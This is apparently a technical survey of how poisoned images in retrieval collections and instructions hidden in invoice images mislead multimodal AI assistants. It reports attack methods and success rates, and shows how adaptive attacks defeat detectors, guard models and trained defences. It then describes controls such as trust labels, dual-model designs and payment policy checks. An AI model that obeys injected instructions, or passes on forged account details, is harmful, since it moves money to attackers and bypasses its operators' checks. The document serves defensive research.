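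| Stored page | Similarity to the question | Returned with k=1 | Returned with k=5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited copy of the payment page | 0.82 | Yes | Yes |
| Genuine payment page | 0.81 | No | Yes |
| Last year's contract | 0.78 | No | Yes |
| Price list | 0.71 | No | Yes |
| Delivery terms | 0.66 | No | Yes |
| Another supplier's contract | 0.64 | No | No |

If the system retrieves only one page (k=1), the model receives the edited page and has nothing to compare it with. With k=5, it also receives the genuine page and may report the conflict. But a larger k also admits lower-scoring forgeries. If the edited page scored only 0.70, it would rank fourth, so the model would receive only the genuine page at k=1 but both pages at k=5.

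A poison therefore has to meet two conditions: the retriever must return it, and the model must then give the attacker's answer. The end-to-end attack success rate is the product of two probabilities:

$$ASR = P(\text{retrieved}) \times P(\text{attacker's answer} \mid \text{retrieved})$$

### Vis-Poison

Liang and colleagues' attack starts with a genuine image that answers the question and changes only the detail that determines the answer. One model plans the edit, an image editor carries it out, and a final check confirms that the result supports the false answer. In one example, an edited version of Rembrandt's self-portrait as Saint Paul shows him holding a sword instead of a book. The attacker adds a single image per question, can't write its caption, and has no access to the retriever or the models.

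The attack works against caption-based retrieval because captions describe a picture as a whole. In the researchers' test, a small model attended to the whole scene when captioning a picture of a rooster, but to the feet when asked how many toes a rooster has. An edit to the feet can therefore determine the answer without appearing in the caption. In shared-embedding retrieval, a small edit barely changes the image's embedding, so the edited picture ranks about where the original would.

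The researchers built the poisons with open models on one graphics card. They made one attempt for each of 6,046 questions from WebQA, a public set of questions about pictures, and got 4,416 usable poisons, or 73%. They sampled 1,260 of these, 140 for each of nine kinds of edit, and tested them in collections of up to 30,000 everyday photographs.

In collections of 30,000 images, caption-based retrieval returned the planted image first for 57.2% to 88.0% of questions, depending on the captioning model and the collection. Shared-embedding retrieval did so for 66.75% to 87.70%. Larger collections were somewhat less vulnerable. When one collection captioned by Claude Sonnet 4.6 grew from 1,000 to 30,000 images, the rate fell from 92.8% to 79.8%.

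Once a model received the poisoned image, it gave the attacker's answer 69.8% of the time, on average across six models that included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. End-to-end success rates, which also depend on the image being retrieved, ranged from 40.16% to 65.40%. Retrieval of the image and the model's response to it seem to be nearly independent. The best caption-based retrieval rate was 88.0%, and Kimi K2.6, the most easily misled model, gave the attacker's answer 73.1% of the time. Multiplying these rates gives 64.3%, close to the highest end-to-end rate reported.

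Edits to colour worked 86.9% of the time, edits to layout 53.9%, and edits to printed signs, labels and numbers 78.6%. That last category is the closest to altering an account number.

The poisoned images also overrode facts the models had learned in training. When a model had answered a question correctly without an image, the poisoned image still switched it to the attacker's answer in 62.4% of cases on average. The test prompt probably contributed, since it included an instruction to base the answer on the retrieved image. This result matters less for the accounts-payable assistant, because no model is likely to have learned a supplier's account number in training. The attack's 76.4% success rate on hard questions, which two open models had both failed to answer unaided, is more relevant.

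All the end-to-end rates come from tests with k=1, so the model never saw competing evidence. The paper also doesn't mention adding the genuine picture to the collection, so the poisoned image was ranked mostly against photographs of something else. A real contract collection would contain the genuine page, which might outrank the edited copy, so the published retrieval rates may be too high for this case.

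In a separate test of 180 cases where the poison ranked first, models that received the top three images instead of one still gave the attacker's answer 63.1% of the time, down only from 70.6%. The two extra images came from the same pool of everyday photographs and probably had no bearing on the question. The test shows that irrelevant images do little to dilute a poison, but not what would happen if a genuine contract contradicted it.

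### Poisoned pages and image-text pairs

Contract pages look more like the material in *One Pic is All it Takes* (Shereen, Ristea and colleagues, 2025), which attacked a collection of 1,000 page images. The attack starts with an unrelated page and makes small changes to its pixels until the retriever ranks it highly for one chosen question and the model gives one chosen answer. The attacker needs access to the internals of both the retriever and the model.

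With that access, the page ranked first in all five runs against CLIP, an older, widely used retriever. Against the newer retrievers ColPali and GME, it ranked first in two to four of the five runs, depending on which model the attack also had to fool. Without that access, the method failed, and pages that the researchers had optimised on other models never reached the top five.

They then asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to draw a suitable page with readable text. Gemini's pages ranked first in three to five of the five runs per setting but hardly changed the answers. GPT-5's pages brought the answers much closer to the attacker's but ranked first in only one or two runs. Neither model's pages did both well, and the rates are rough because there were so few runs.

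Vis-Poison needed no access either, probably because it changes what the picture shows. Any model that reads the picture correctly will read the false detail. Pixel changes, by contrast, tend to exploit the quirks of one model.

*Poisoned-MRAG* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports much higher success rates, but under conditions more favorable to the attacker. In the systems it tested, the user submits a picture with a question, and the collection stores images paired with text. For each question, the attacker planted five pairs, each containing an exact copy of the user's picture and text that repeated the question and then asserted the false answer. In a collection of 481,782 pairs, the attack succeeded in 98% of cases, averaged over eight models and 50 questions. The retriever returned only three pairs, so the planted pairs could fill all three places.

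The attacker has to know the user's picture and question in advance. The picture is the harder of the two to know, but an outsider who sends an invoice already has it if the assistant uses the invoice image as the search query. They would still have to plant the pairs in the collection.

*MM-POISONRAG* (Ha, Zhan et al., 2025) reports success rates of up to 56% from planting only one image-text pair per question, when the attacker knows the retriever's internals. In the same tests with the LLaVA model, an attacker without any access reached at most 40.0%.

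Their second attack used a single planted item to corrupt the answers to every question, and it cut accuracy to 0% when the attacker had full access to the whole system. It exploits the way CLIP-style retrievers place text questions and images in separate regions of a shared embedding space. If the attacker pushes an image towards the questions' region, it can outscore every genuine image. Shereen and colleagues tried a similar attack on ColPali and GME, where the two regions are much closer together, and the planted page never ranked first.

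| Attack | What the attacker plants for each question | What the attacker must know | Items the model receives | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | One edited picture | The question | 1 | 40.16% to 65.40% end to end |
| Shereen and colleagues, pixel changes | One altered page | The question and the internals of both models | 1 | Ranked first in two to five of five runs |
| Liu and colleagues | Five image-text pairs | The question and the user's picture | 3 | 98% on the larger collection |
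| Ha and colleagues, no access | One image-text pair | The question | 1 | Up to 40.0% with LLaVA |

### Why a false fact gives a detector nothing to find

An injection detector looks for text meant to direct the model. A forged payment page contains no commands. Like a genuine page, it gives an account number for the supplier, and the model does its job properly when it answers from the page. Only the number is wrong, and examining the wording cannot reveal that.

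Liang and colleagues tested several attacks against the same text check, which combined an injection detector with fact-checking on the web. The check blocked every sample of PoisonedEye, an earlier attack that relies on planted instructions. It blocked only 22.78% of Vis-Poison's images, because it received only their captions, which usually left out the false detail. Even a caption that included the account number would probably pass, since a supplier's private bank details rarely appear on the web.

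Looking for signs of tampering did worse. TruFor, a program that detects forged images, flagged 3.89% of the poisoned pictures at its default setting.

### Getting stored images out

Attackers can also extract a collection's contents. In *Walking the Embedding Space*, Jica, Verberne and colleagues (2026) attacked systems that answer a user's picture with another picture, such as a medical assistant that returns a comparable scan. The attacker, who is a user of the system, submits an image with a harmless written request. Inside the image, the attacker places faint text instructing the model to reproduce whatever the retriever found.

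To reach new parts of the collection, the attack blends one of the attacker's own images with one it has already recovered. The blend's embedding tends to fall between the two, so the retriever often returns an item the attacker hasn't seen. The attack favours recovered images that keep leading to new ones.

In runs of 2,500 queries, the attack recovered up to 611 distinct radiology images, 566 document scans and 416 general pictures. These counts are upper limits, since the matching measure also matched 5.2% to 12.7% of unrelated pairs. Under a stricter pixel-by-pixel measure, the count of document scans was 318. During these runs, the retriever fetched about 10% of the 10,537 stored documents but only about 1% of the 79,793 radiology images.

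Hiding the instruction in the image made the attack only slightly less effective. In shorter runs, the attack recovered 585 images, compared with 607 when the researchers typed the instruction into the prompt. However, the systems had no safeguards, and the researchers ran no detector on the images and tested each setting only once.

The accounts-payable assistant returns text to a clerk, so a stranger who emails an invoice couldn't collect pictures this way. The risk would be more direct if the company gave suppliers a chat window that searches the same collection. Jica and colleagues also mention a version of the attack in which an innocent user submits the attacker's image, but they didn't test it.

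### Controls on the collection

A company can restrict who adds pages, which pages a search can return and how the system handles disagreement between pages. The five papers mostly start with the poisoned content already in the collection. None of them measures the effect of write permissions, separation by source, per-user access checks or deletion by origin, so the case for these controls rests on how retrieval works. There is some experimental evidence for checking pages against each other.

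Write permissions are the first defense because every poisoning attack depends on adding something to the collection. If the storage system accepts additions only from named employees, a stranger can't plant a page directly, but they can still send a forged contract amendment and hope that one of those employees files it. The forgery may look flawless, so the employee should confirm any bank details through a contact the company already has on file, and the harness shouldn't file incoming attachments automatically.

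Separation by source limits the damage from a page that gets in anyway. The company could keep signed contracts, supplier correspondence and saved web pages in separate collections, or label each page with its origin, and then search only the signed contracts for bank details. Access checks work in the same way, by limiting the search to pages that the current user may open. For a user $u$ and a set of permitted origins $O$, the retriever would search only

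$$D_{u,O} = \{\, I \in D : u \text{ may read } I \text{ and } \mathrm{origin}(I) \in O \,\}$$

The retriever has to apply this filter before it picks the top k. In the toy ranking with k=1, filtering afterwards would remove the edited page, which was the only result, and leave the model with nothing. The harness should also choose $O$ by a fixed rule, so that no retrieved page can cause the model to widen the search.

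If the labels and permissions are correct, a page outside $D_{u,O}$ can't reach the model through this search, however well it would have scored. The check has to use the clerk's own permissions, because the assistant's account can often read everything. It also has to use the permissions in force at the moment of the query, because the clerk may have lost access since the company built the index. Captions need the same protection as the pictures they describe.

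Per-user permission checks would stop the attacker described by Jica and colleagues from extracting pages without the right to open them, but would not protect the clerk from a false page that the clerk is allowed to read.

The harness can catch a planted page by comparing it with evidence from someone else. Just retrieving more pages is a weak substitute. Shereen and colleagues found that an attack prepared for one retrieved page (k=1) stopped working when five were retrieved (k=5). When they prepared it for k=5, it worked again against CLIP, but not against ColPali or GME.

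Counting pages that agree isn't enough either, because forged pages can agree with each other. In Liu and colleagues' attack, five forged pairs could fill all three places in the results. When the researchers removed exact copies of the same image, only one forgery remained among the three results, but the attack still succeeded 54% of the time on one collection, down from 98%, and 78% on the other, down from 96%. The filter compared file hashes, so an attacker could avoid it by changing one pixel in each copy.

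Shereen and colleagues expect that majority voting would easily detect their single planted page, but they didn't test this. They cite RobustRAG, a method for text collections that produces a separate answer from each retrieved document and then combines the answers. They say it resists poisoning but loses considerable accuracy on clean data.

A payment needs a stricter rule than a vote among retrieved pages. The harness can use the supplier number, instead of a similarity search, to look up the account number in a record that staff have verified, then compare it with the number on the retrieved page. If the two differ, the payment stops, regardless of which number appears on more pages. Two documents count as independent only if different people control them, so an invoice and an amendment from the same mailbox count as one source.

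Deleting pages by origin helps when a forgery has already entered the collection. Suppose the company learns that a criminal has been using a supplier's mailbox since March. Staff can use the origin record that the intake service created to find every page sent from that mailbox since then. They have to delete the captions and embeddings along with the pictures, and find any values that the assistant copied from those pages into supplier records. If the harness logs which pages it supplied for each answer, staff can list the payments that relied on the forged pages and check them first.

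## How much do filters, text extraction and model training help?

Controls on the contract collection don't stop a stranger from emailing the 4,800-euro invoice with an instruction printed across the top. The company can warn the model about such instructions, use a model whose developer trained it to ignore them, or screen or alter the image before the model reads it. Each of these defences can lower the attack success rate, but any attack that gets past them still reaches a model that can draft payments.

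Chen and colleagues tried seven simple defences on the images from their tool-call test. The table shows how often the model still issued the attacker's exact call.

| Defence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| Warning: treat text in images as data | 36% | 11% | 14% |
| Warning: call tools only when the user asks (tool suppression) | 46% | 8% | 18% |
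| Heavy JPEG compression | 21% | 24% | 65% |
| Halve the resolution, then restore the size | 4% | 25% | 57% |
| Add extracted text, minus suspected injections | 38% | 19% | 46% |
| The same, plus a warning | 32% | 3% | 16% |
| Add all extracted text, marked as untrusted | 21% | 6% | 5% |

The researchers had prepared these images against undefended models and didn't revise them for any of the defences. The rates therefore apply to an attacker who doesn't know about the defence, and an adaptive attack would probably do better. The drops may also overstate the defences' effect, because the undefended rates come from a search that stopped at the first success, and an image that worked once might fail on a second try even without a defence.

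### Warnings in the prompt

The tool suppression warning instructed the model never to call a tool unless the user's current message explicitly requested it, and described what an injected instruction might look like. It cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate from 85% to 18% but left GPT-5.5's at 46%. A company therefore can't assume that a warning that works on one model will work on another.

This warning is also a poor fit for the accounts-payable assistant. The clerk asks for a payment, so a payment call with the attacker's account number would still comply with the rule.

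Warning a model about injected instructions can make it more likely to follow them. *ARGUS* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested two warnings on Qwen2-VL-7B, a small open model. Without a defence, the model carried out the injected instruction in 25.1% of cases. A general warning to be vigilant reduced that to 10.7%, but telling the model to ignore instructions in the image raised it to 31.5%. In tests with injected speech on an audio model, both warnings more than doubled the rate. Lu and colleagues suspect that such warnings draw the model's attention to the injected text.

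Chen and colleagues' OpenClaw simulation contained several warnings, but they rarely stopped a message and image tuned to get past them. Warnings are still worth testing because they take almost no effort to add.

### Compressing, shrinking and cleaning the image

Compressing or shrinking an image is meant to blur the injected text. Halving the resolution worked very well on GPT-5.5 but poorly on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had also followed instructions in tiny and faint text in the earlier tests. An attacker who expects blurring can use larger type.

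Shrinking an image can also make its genuine text unreadable. Halving the invoice's resolution raises the height of the smallest readable capitals from about 1.1 to 2.3 millimetres, roughly the height of capitals in 9-point type. Bank details in a footer with smaller type might become unreadable, and enlarging the image again doesn't restore them. Shrinking can also let an attacker hide text that appears only in the smaller image.

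Diffusion purification, a more thorough method, adds noise to the image and then uses an image-generating model to remove it, along with any fine pixel pattern an attacker has added. In *AVERT*, Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested it against computed pixel changes on four open models. It reduced average attack success from 86–90% to zero, but three of the models kept only 67.5% to 69.1% of their usual scores across thirteen benchmarks, with the largest losses on documents, charts and web pages. The method erases fine text, so it is a poor choice for invoices.

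Lu and colleagues instead used an image-editing model to remove the injected instruction. No attack succeeded, and the model given the edited images answered the user's question correctly almost as often as it did with clean images. Editing took about 13 seconds per image, which an accounts department could tolerate. But the instruction was in a separate white block beside the picture, so it could be removed without changing anything else. Removing an instruction from an invoice might also change a digit in the account number.

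### Extracting the text

Chen and colleagues used a second model, GPT-5-mini, to transcribe each page. In two of the three versions, it also left out anything it classified as an injection. Those two generally did worse than the third, which passed on all the text with a line before and after it marking it as untrusted. The third version reduced the rates to 21%, 6% and 5%, the most consistent result of the seven.

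One possible explanation is that the filtered transcript didn't mention the attacker's line, but the model could still read it in the image. In all three versions, the model received the original image along with the text. The tests therefore don't show what would happen if the harness sent only the text.

*Image-based Prompt Injection* (2026) suggests a similar approach, replacing the image with a sanitised description written for the user's question. The main model would never process the untrusted image itself, so pixel changes and picture puzzles could affect it only through the description. The model would also lose any layout, stamps or signatures that the description left out.

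The attacker would then target the model that writes the description, since it reads the same page and could follow an instruction there to report a different account number. Conventional text-recognition software doesn't follow instructions, but it copies an injected command into the transcript along with the rest of the page. Tang and Shin found that it also reads blurred and skewed text much less reliably.

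A company can scan the transcript for suspicious instructions before the model receives it. For a PDF, the scan has to cover both the text layer and a transcript of the rendered page.

### Classifiers that examine the picture

A VLM can also act as a guard that examines each image before the main model acts on it. In *Beyond the Verdict*, Lee and Choi (2026) tested six general-purpose models as guards. They took 2,092 screenshots of real web pages, wrote harmless user requests for each, and added text to the pages. Some of this text was meant to divert an agent from the request, and the rest was either consistent with the request or unrelated page copy. The guard received the request and the screenshot and had to decide whether any text on the page conflicted with the request and, if so, mark where it was.

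| Guard model | Attacks caught | Attacks caught and correctly located | False alarms on harmless pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 73.4% | 64.0% | 11.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63.4% | 1.8% | 47.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 54.1% | 42.6% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 48.2% | 45.3% | 12.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 42.1% | 20.1% | 17.6% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 40.3% | 4.7% | 11.8% |

The best guard missed more than a quarter of the attacks, even though the attacks had not been adapted to evade it. The false-alarm rates are probably higher than a company would see on ordinary files, because the harmless pages also contained added text in the same style as the attacks. Lee and Choi didn't test dedicated guardrail products, which may do better.

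About 81% of GPT-5.6-luna's false alarms came from the added harmless text, which the model detected but wrongly classified as conflicting with the user's request. An invoice could cause the same error, because invoices normally contain instructions such as "please pay within 14 days to the account below".

The reported location matters when a person has to review the alert. Llama-4-Scout often gave the right verdict but pointed to an unrelated part of the page. A reviewer who checked that part would find nothing wrong and might dismiss a genuine warning.

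### Training the model to ignore embedded instructions

Developers can train a model on examples of injections and reward it for following the user instead. Lu and colleagues did this with Qwen2-VL-7B, and the success rate of injected instructions fell from 25.1% to 2.3%. Accuracy on clean images also fell, from 49.6% to 40.7%. Training a model to ignore some instructions may also make it worse at following the user's.

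Large developers seem to manage this trade-off better. In the benchmark from Anthropic's system card, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded about ten times as often against GPT-5.5 as against Claude Opus 5. Training probably explains much of that gap, though the figures don't isolate its effect. For a company that rents its model, choosing a resistant one is the easiest defence to adopt because it requires no new software and applies at every retrieval point.

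### Steering the model's activations

ARGUS, from the 2026 computer-vision conference CVPR, changes the model's hidden states (activations) while the model writes its answer.

Lu and colleagues first gave Qwen2-VL-7B images with an injected instruction and recorded its activations in two situations. In one, the reply answered the user's question, and in the other it did what the attacker wanted. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to distinguish the two. In most layers, it was right nearly 100% of the time. For activations $a$, the probe calculates a score $w \cdot a + b$, which is positive when the model is following the attacker. ARGUS then moves the activations in the opposite direction:

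$$a' = a - \alpha w, \qquad \alpha = \max\left(0,\; \frac{w \cdot a + b + \tau}{\|w\|^2}\right)$$

Here $\tau$ is a safety margin. If the score is already below $-\tau$, $\alpha$ is zero and nothing changes. Otherwise, the move brings the score to exactly $-\tau$, on the user's side of the boundary. The first word-piece of each answer gets a fixed push instead.

Several directions separate the two behaviours, and some damage the model's answers more than others. ARGUS therefore searches for a combination that preserves correct answers. It steers only when another probe detects an injection, and it replaces the reply with a refusal if a final check suggests the steering failed.

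With ARGUS, the injected instruction succeeded in 0.1% of image tests. Accuracy on clean images stayed at 49.6%, and ARGUS added about three milliseconds per image. Without the final check, the injected instruction succeeded in 4.3% of tests.

These results are excellent, but the test was easy. Every attack used the same kind of command, an order to ignore other instructions and print some random strings, and the attacker didn't revise it. ARGUS also needs access to the model's activations, so a company could use it on an open model it runs itself but not on one that another company hosts, such as GPT-5.5.

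Nguyen and colleagues did let the attacker adapt. Their defence, AVERT, looks for activations that differ from those produced by clean images and tests whether the answer depends on them. If it does, AVERT removes them and the model answers again. AVERT also treats an answer as suspicious if the model would be just as likely to give it in reply to an unrelated question, such as a simple sum.

On Qwen2-VL, AVERT reduced average attack success from 86.1% to 0.6%. Attackers who knew how it worked and adapted their images to it succeeded in 22.9% to 25.8% of cases. When they also tried to avoid its tests, their success rate fell to between 0% and 14.6%, because hiding the injection weakened it. AVERT still helps against well-informed attackers, but far less than against attackers who don't know how it works. It also addresses only computed pixel changes, which rarely work on commercial models,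 and doesn't address readable text in an image, which does work on them.

### What happened when attackers adapted

The best evidence on adaptation comes from text attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked twelve published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. They used three automated methods, and the one they used most against prompt injection defences worked much like Chen and colleagues' search. They also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

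| Defence | How it works | Success rate after adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks off the trusted text | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on injections | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Classify text as safe or unsafe | Above 90% |
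| PIGuard | Classifies text as safe or unsafe | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the task again without the user's request and looks for the same tool calls | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew the method |

The benchmark's fixed, old attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and a reported 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign.

Many of the successful texts presented the attacker's task as a company policy or as a step the model had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. They didn't tell the model to ignore anything. A detector strict enough to flag such texts would also flag many genuine ones.

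Nasr and colleagues tested no images, and their automated attacks on the detectors received the detector's confidence score after every attempt, which a stranger emailing invoices wouldn't see. The exact rates therefore don't carry over to the accounts-payable assistant. But marking extracted text as untrusted, the most consistent defence in Chen and colleagues' table, resembles Spotlighting. A company shouldn't count on the 5% or even the 21% until someone tests this marking against an adaptive attack.

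### The arithmetic of false alarms

A filter with a high detection rate can still produce mostly false alarms, because hostile files are rare. Suppose a company processes one million images, of which 100 are hostile. A filter that catches 95% of hostile images and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones would flag 95 hostile images and 9,999 harmless ones. These figures are assumptions, and more favourable than any in Lee and Choi's test.

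| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 hostile images | 95 | 5 |
| 999,900 harmless images | 9,999 | 989,901 |

The filter misses five attacks and raises about 10,000 false alarms. The chance that a flagged image is hostile is

$$\frac{95}{95 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.94\%$$

or about one in 106. If each review takes two minutes, the staff need about 336 hours to find the 95 attacks. For half the alarms to be genuine, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500.

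The burden of false alarms depends heavily on volume. An accounts department that receives 10,000 invoices a year would get about 100 false alarms, or two a week, which a clerk can handle. But the clerk may still become careless if years pass without a real attack.

The five misses are less certain than they look, because the calculation treats every hostile image as an independent draw. If someone sends 20 different images and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is

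$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$$

An attacker with access to the same filter can rehearse in private and send only an image that passes.

### What a filter is worth

Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful, because they block some unsophisticated attacks and are easy to deploy. Khodayari and colleagues found the web injections in their study by searching for stock phrases, which a simple filter could also look for.

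Filters also make attackers work harder. Ghostcommit needed an image only because AI code reviewers had caught the plain-text version. Nasr and colleagues' competition gives a rough idea of how much harder. On one task, 11.1% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning on, but only 0.4% did when MELON protected it. These rates depend heavily on who took part. In another challenge, submissions succeeded more often with PromptGuard than without it on five of six models, even though a detector is unlikely to make a model easier to attack.

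An alert can also help staff find other suspect files. If the filter flags an invoice from a supplier's real address, someone may have taken over that mailbox, and staff can use the origin records to find everything else sent from it. This works best when the filter marks the suspicious text and keeps a copy of the file. The sender should get no hint of the verdict, because it would help them revise the image.

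A filter that searches for instructions won't catch a false account number, and a high detection rate in a vendor's test doesn't guarantee that the product will catch an image an attacker has revised to evade it. An alert should hold the payment until the clerk has checked the supplier's details against a verified record. An invoice that raises no alert should get no extra permissions, because a careful attacker will have tested it until it passed.

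## How can the system keep retrieved content from choosing its actions?

The most dependable approach is to accept that some images will fool the model and design the system to limit the harm when they do. David C argued for this in his National Cyber Security Centre article of 8 December 2025, because he doubts that anyone will ever fully fix prompt injection inside the model. He tells developers to assume that an attacker can use every tool the model can call. He adds that a language model may not suit the job if the organisation can't accept the risk that remains after restricting those tools.

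He also cites a rule of thumb from an online exchange between Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, and Baibhav Bista. While a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger can email an invoice to the accounts department but can't draft its payments or search its contracts, so a model reading that invoice shouldn't be able to do those things either.

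### Keeping the reader away from the tools

The same idea appears in Biba's 1977 integrity model, which Seip and colleagues apply to AI agents. Integrity here means protection from unauthorised changes, and Biba's model forbids high-integrity components from reading low-integrity data. Whatever a component reads can influence what it does, so a component that reads a stranger's file is no more trustworthy than the stranger. The accounts-payable assistant breaks this rule whenever it processes an invoice, because the AI model that reads the invoice can also draft the payment.

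If the company applied the rule strictly, its assistant could pay invoices but couldn't read them. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed a way around this. He wanted an assistant that could update his to-do list from an email but wouldn't obey an email telling it to delete all his messages.

His design was the split between a privileged model, which plans and calls tools, and a quarantined model, which only reads. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describe how the two can work together without the privileged model seeing what the other one read:

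1. The privileged model asks the quarantined model to find an email address in a document.
2. The quarantined model returns the address to the harness, which stores it under a name such as `$VAR`.
3. The privileged model sees only the name, and asks the harness to send an email to `$VAR`.
4. The harness replaces the name with the address and sends the email.

This protection doesn't depend on how the attacker hides an instruction. A faint line of text, a picture puzzle or a computed pixel change may mislead the quarantined model, but none of them reaches the model that chooses the actions.

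The split protects the assistant's control flow (which actions run, in what order and under what conditions) but not its data flow (the values that go into those actions). Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction for agents that operate a computer, and they also count the answers used to choose between two branches of a plan as data.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) explains that when the plan is fixed, an injection can't add a tool call, but it can cause a wrong answer, which the plan then uses. In one of the paper's examples, the quarantined model copies private notes into a reply, and the plan sends it. The accounts department could lose money the same way. The plan would make only the payment the clerk asked for, but it would send the money to the outsider's account.

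### Trust labels in CaMeL and FIDES

Two systems from 2025 keep the two models and add trust labels, which the harness attaches to values to record whether untrusted content influenced them. Before the harness runs a tool call, it checks the labels against a written policy.

Willison welcomed Google DeepMind's CaMeL partly because it addresses a flaw in his own pattern. CaMeL first has the privileged model turn the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how the system runs. An interpreter executes the program line by line, calling the tools and the quarantined model as needed. It labels each value with where it came from and who may read it. Each policy is an ordinary Python function that checks a tool call and its labels and returns "allow" or "deny". One policy, for instance, permits a password change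 only if the new password came from a trusted source.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft system that plans one step at a time. When a tool returns a result, the harness shows the trusted parts to the planner and hides the untrusted parts in variables. The planner can have a quarantined model answer questions about a variable. It can also read the variable directly, but the whole conversation then becomes untrusted. From then on, the policy blocks consequential actions, which are those that change records, move money, send data out or are hard to undo.

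Both systems need a rule for values that come from several sources. If $T$ means trusted and $U$ untrusted, a value $z$ made from $x$ and $y$ gets the label

$$\ell_z = \ell_x \sqcup \ell_y, \qquad T \sqcup U = U$$

so one untrusted ingredient makes the result untrusted. For confidentiality, FIDES records the set of people who may read each value and keeps only those who may read every ingredient. Suppose the clerk, the legal department and supplier A may all read supplier A's contract, but only the clerk and the legal department may read supplier B's price list. A letter that draws on both documents is then for the clerk and the legal department only, and the harness would refuse to email it to supplier A.

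| | Dual-model pattern | CaMeL | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who plans | The privileged model | The privileged model, which writes a whole program first | The privileged model, one step at a time |
| Who reads untrusted content | The quarantined model | The quarantined model | The quarantined model, or the planner if it opens a variable |
| What the labels record | No labels | Each value's source and permitted readers | The integrity and permitted readers of each value and of the conversation |
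| Where the harness checks policy | No policy check | Before each tool call | Before each tool call |

The guarantees depend on the labels being accurate. The accounts department can take the labels from the intake service's origin records. Costa and colleagues mention that a system might upgrade a document to trusted after an injection detector has passed it, but warn that relying on detectors can weaken the guarantee. Given how often detectors missed adapted attacks, such an upgrade would undo much of the benefit.

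The system also has to keep labels when it stores data. If it copies an outsider's account number into a supplier's file without the label, the next payment check will compare that number with itself.

### Tracing the invoice

Suppose the clerk selects the 4,800-euro invoice and asks the assistant to prepare the payment to supplier 1047. The privileged model sees her request and a name for the attachment, and writes a plan:

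```
record = supplier_record("1047")         # trusted: staff verified it
fields = quarantined_model(attachment_1,
             returns = {amount: euros, account: bank_account})

# untrusted
draft_payment("1047", fields.account, fields.amount)
```

The harness then runs the plan, and checks this policy just before the last line:

```
policy for draft_payment(supplier, account, amount):
    if supplier is not labelled trusted:          reject
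    if account != supplier_record(supplier).account:  reject
    otherwise:                                    allow
```

The quarantined model reads the picture of the invoice and must return two typed values, an amount in euros and a bank account number. The harness discards anything that doesn't fit those types. If the invoice is genuine, the account matches the supplier's record, and the harness drafts a payment of 4,800 euros.

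| What the outsider does to the invoice | What happens |
|---|---|
| Adds a line telling the assistant to email the contracts to a stranger | Nothing gets sent, because the plan has no email step and the quarantined model has no tools |
| Replaces the supplier's account number | The number differs from the record, so the harness rejects the payment |
| Changes the amount to 48,000 euros | The harness drafts a payment of 48,000 euros |
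| Leaves 4,800 on the page but makes the model report 48,000 | The same, and the clerk sees nothing wrong with the page |

Type limits keep out instructions, which need free text, but they don't keep out false values. A false amount passes because it has the correct type. Seip and colleagues built test cases on this weakness, in which the attacker's value has the same type as the one the user expects.

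The account check greatly reduces the damage because the money can only go to the supplier's verified account. A stranger gains nothing directly from inflating the amount, but a dishonest supplier would. To catch inflated bills, the policy also needs to compare the amount with another figure, such as the amount still open on the purchase order. That order must come from a source the outsider can't write to. Some bills, like those for electricity, have no agreed total. For these, the company could set a ceiling based on earlier bills and send anything above it to a person.

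The supplier number in the trace comes from the clerk because, if the quarantined model read it from the invoice, the outsider would choose which record the policy check used. The harness could also fill in the account number from the record and use the one on the invoice only to detect a mismatch. A bug in the comparison then couldn't redirect the money.

The company has to decide, for each field of each consequential action, which source may supply it and what to compare it with, because a blanket rule about trust labels would be too strict or too loose. The strictest policy that Costa and colleagues describe allows a consequential action only if the decision and every value in it are trusted. It would block all invoice payments, because the amount always comes from the invoice. Their experiments used looser policies that checked whether untrusted content had influenced the decision to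 act, but not whether the values were trusted. Such a policy would allow a payment to the outsider's account number.

FIDES treats answers to the user as harmless, so its policies wouldn't stop a false report to the clerk that the bank details match. In the trace, ordinary code compares the account numbers, and the harness can show the clerk that result instead of a model's output. The harness can also mark which figures on her screen came from the invoice.

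### Checking the order of actions in advance

A policy that applies to one tool call at a time can't easily express a requirement about the whole task. For example, the company may want the assistant to check for duplicates before it drafts any payment and to notify the clerk after every draft. CaMeLoT, an extension of CaMeL, checks requirements like these before any tool runs.

It converts the program that the privileged model wrote into a map of every path the program could take. A model checker, software that searches such a map exhaustively, then tests each rule. The two rules for invoices would look like this:

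$$\mathbf{AG}(\text{draft\_payment} \Rightarrow \text{duplicate\_check\_called})$$

$$\mathbf{AG}(\text{draft\_payment} \Rightarrow \mathbf{AF}\,\text{notify\_clerk})$$

$\mathbf{AG}$ means "at every point on every path" and $\mathbf{AF}$ means "eventually, on every path". If a rule fails, the checker produces a path that breaks it. The privileged model then receives a description of that path and can try to repair the plan.

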